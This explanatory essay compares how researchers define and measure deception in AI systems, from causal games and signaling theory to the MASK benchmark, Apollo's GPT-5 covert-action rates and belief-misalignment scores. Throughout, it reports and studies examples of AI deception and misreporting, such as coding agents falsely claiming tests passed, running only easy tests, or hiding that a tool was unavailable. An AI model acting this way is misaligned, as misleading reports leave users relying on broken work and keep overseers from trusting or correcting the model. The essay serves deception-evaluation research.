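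Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception for AI systems in causal games, which are causal diagrams that include the decisions and payoffs of several agents. In their definition, as restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), a sender deceives a target about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it.

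Belief and intention are defined here only by behavior. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed.

In one example, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The player knows its own type and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees only this move and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

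In equilibrium, the player always defends and the opponent attacks only if the player retreats. A weak player gets 2 points by defending but only 1 by retreating, because retreating brings an attack. This bluff meets all the conditions for deception:

- The opponent acts as though it had seen a strong player, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes that the player is strong.
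- The weak player intends to prevent the attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would retreat and get 3 points.
- The weak player does not believe that it is strong.

The definition is exact enough for a computer to check whether a policy is deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues used such a check to keep agents from learning deceptive policies in two small games, and the agents learned the best honest policy in both.

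Behavioral definitions of deception don't require intent. Under one by Peter Park and colleagues, discussed in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a system is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) adapts the biological definition, counting a system as deceptive if its signals lead others to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system.

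Some evaluators test for lying rather than deception. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a model answers a question under pressure to lie and then answers it three times without pressure. If the answer under pressure contradicts the others, it counts as a lie. This separates honesty from accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is mistaken but not lying.

### Four cases

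The definitions give different verdicts on four invented cases.

1. A chatbot tells a user that people use only 10 percent of their brains, because its training data often repeats this error. It would give the same answer whether or not anyone believed it.
2. A coding agent reports that all ten of a program's tests passed, although its activations show that it represents two of them as failed.
3. Another coding agent runs only the two easiest tests and reports, truthfully, that every test it ran passed. The user concludes that the program works, but it doesn't.
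4. A model that learned the game of strong and weak players by trial and error defends when it is weak.

In the second and third cases, the user believes the report, and training rewarded the agent for reports that users accepted.

| Definition | Common error | Known falsehood | Misleading truth | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | No | If it intends to mislead | If it intends to mislead | If it intends to mislead and the opponent falls for it |
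| Signaling games | Only if the error earned a reward | Yes | Yes | Only if it raises the opponent's estimate |
| Causal games (Ward and colleagues) | No | If it would admit the failures once approval was certain | If it would mention the missing tests once approval was certain | Yes |
| Behavioral (Park and colleagues) | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contradicts its answer without pressure | No | If it admits the failures without pressure | No | Only if it bluffs in words |

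A chatbot that repeats a common misconception is a borderline case of deception under Park's definition, because one could say that it pursues likely text instead of the truth. Under the signaling definition, whether the chatbot deceives depends on its training. If human raters shared the misconception and rewarded the chatbot for repeating it, the chatbot benefited from misleading the user, which counts as deception.

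The two most mathematical definitions classify the bluff differently. If weak players always defend, seeing a player defend leaves the probability that the player is strong at 90 percent. The bluff is therefore not misleading by Skyrms's test, although the weak player deceives the opponent by Ward's definition. If weak players defended only half the time, seeing a player defend would raise the probability to about 95 percent, and the bluff would be deceptive by both definitions.

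Examples from biology raise the same problem. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal is still deceptive once the prey have learned to expect this. Fallis and Lewis think it is. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of what a signal means to explain how the receiver is misled.

### How evaluators define deception

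Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use several of these definitions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both a deceptive intention and deceptive behavior. It tests models by asking whether one person can contact another through a chain of links. According to Shkolnikov, the paper treats a difference in error rates between complete and broken chains as evidence of a hidden intention. But a model might also make such errors because a missing link is hard to notice. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs graders not to count ordinary mistakes, openly harmful advice, or accidental mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer as deception.

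*Lying to Win* (2026) asks a model to secretly choose an object from a list, then copies the conversation and asks each copy about a different object. If every copy says no, the paper counts this as deception, because the model has denied its own choice. Shkolnikov's objection to a similar game applies here. A model asked to choose silently may not settle on anything until someone questions it, in which case it has no secret to lie about.

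Other evaluators look only at whether the output is misleading. *ASSERT* (2026) defines conversational deception as material misrepresentation, and rejects a definition that requires intention because a transcript does not reveal intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the company's safety tests of that model, includes two tests that also leave out intent. One measures how often models make misleading claims about their work on coding tasks, such as claiming checks they never ran. The other measures how often they fail to mention that a search tool was unavailable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often.

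Evaluations differ on whether true but misleading statements count as deception. The MASK benchmark does not classify them as lies. But according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the card separates non-deception from truthfulness, and non-deception includes avoiding false impressions created by framing.

### Whether the definition changes the results

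The measured rate of deception can depend heavily on the definition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that a stricter definition of deception reduced the rate of covert actions in one coding environment from 57 percent to 2.1 percent. Apollo describes the effect on GPT-5's average across 24 environments, now 2.46 percent, as slight. But if the environments count equally, this change alone lowered the average by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the new average itself.

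The choice of measure can also change which task looks most deceptive. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied five measures to simulated conversations in four tasks. Their own measure, belief misalignment, is how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are by the end of the conversation, divided by the number of statements. A bargaining task ranked highest on the number of deceptive statements but lowest on belief misalignment. A charity appeal ranked highest on belief misalignment but lowest on the number of false statements. Scores varied widely within each task, so the exact order is uncertain.

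The measures can disagree because a true statement can offset a lie when belief misalignment is calculated. Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer is 50 percent confident that it has each. The seller says that it has both, and the buyer becomes 90 percent confident of each. The buyer's error about the garage grows by 0.4 and the error about the garden shrinks by 0.4, so the belief misalignment is 0, although half of the seller's statements were false.

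Abdulhai and colleagues prefer belief misalignment because it agreed best with people's ratings of 60 conversations. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the count of deceptive statements. Yet the paper's headline result, that models deceive in about 26 percent of turns by default, matches the count's average across the four tasks.

### Purposes, beliefs and intentions

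Some of this disagreement comes from different purposes. Someone who relies on a coding agent needs to know whether its reports are misleading, whatever the reason. OpenAI similarly tests for misrepresentation, partly because misrepresentation makes a model's work harder to supervise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about detecting strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. It leaves out flattery because developers can measure it and train models to do less of it, while a strategically deceptive model might work against such efforts.

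The reason for a false statement matters when judging whether it is deceptive. An opossum that plays dead is deceptive in a sense, but it acts on instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent may think. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

To illustrate the problem, Shkolnikov describes a program that flips two coins, one to decide whether to trade on inside information and the other to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program trades and does not admit it, but it does not choose silence because of any effect on the user. A better test is whether a model prefers false answers mainly when they bring an advantage, for example by denying trades it made but not confessing to trades it didn't make. In experiments with two families of models, Shkolnikov found that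 some deceptive-looking behavior arose without the proposed mechanism. But changing what the recipient knew could change a model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is evidence of something closer to a strategy.

It can also be unclear what a model believes. In one MASK scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether some documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini almost always dropped its MASK roles when they told it to stop role-playing. But when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini then believed that it was Qwen, its answer was an error, but a test that compared that answer with Gemini's usual one would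 count it as a lie.

Two evaluators can share a purpose, such as predicting whether a model will deceive its developers in untested situations, and still disagree about whether a false report in a test came from a strategy, a reflex or role-play. These causes may lead to very different behavior later. New definitions cannot settle the disagreement because it is about how the model works, just as splitting "force" into momentum and kinetic energy did not explain where the energy went in collisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions in the relevant sense. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution about the word "deception" unless experiments show that a model privately represents the truth while misleading someone.

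Defenders of behavioral definitions can reply that people don't need to answer this question to measure and reduce harm. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to keep listeners' beliefs accurate, and its belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. This reply is good when the tests resemble how people will use the model, but much weaker for a model that might behave honestly only during tests.

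Another reply is to define belief by behavior, as Ward and colleagues do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that attributing beliefs to models can help predict their outputs, and leaves open whether beliefs require a particular kind of internal state. But the definition in causal games can give odd results. A weak player that always defends does not count as believing that it is weak, even though it has observed its own type, because it would also have defended if it were strong. An evaluator could look for other situations in which the player acts differently when it is weak, but would then have to decide which of those situations reveal what it believes during the game.
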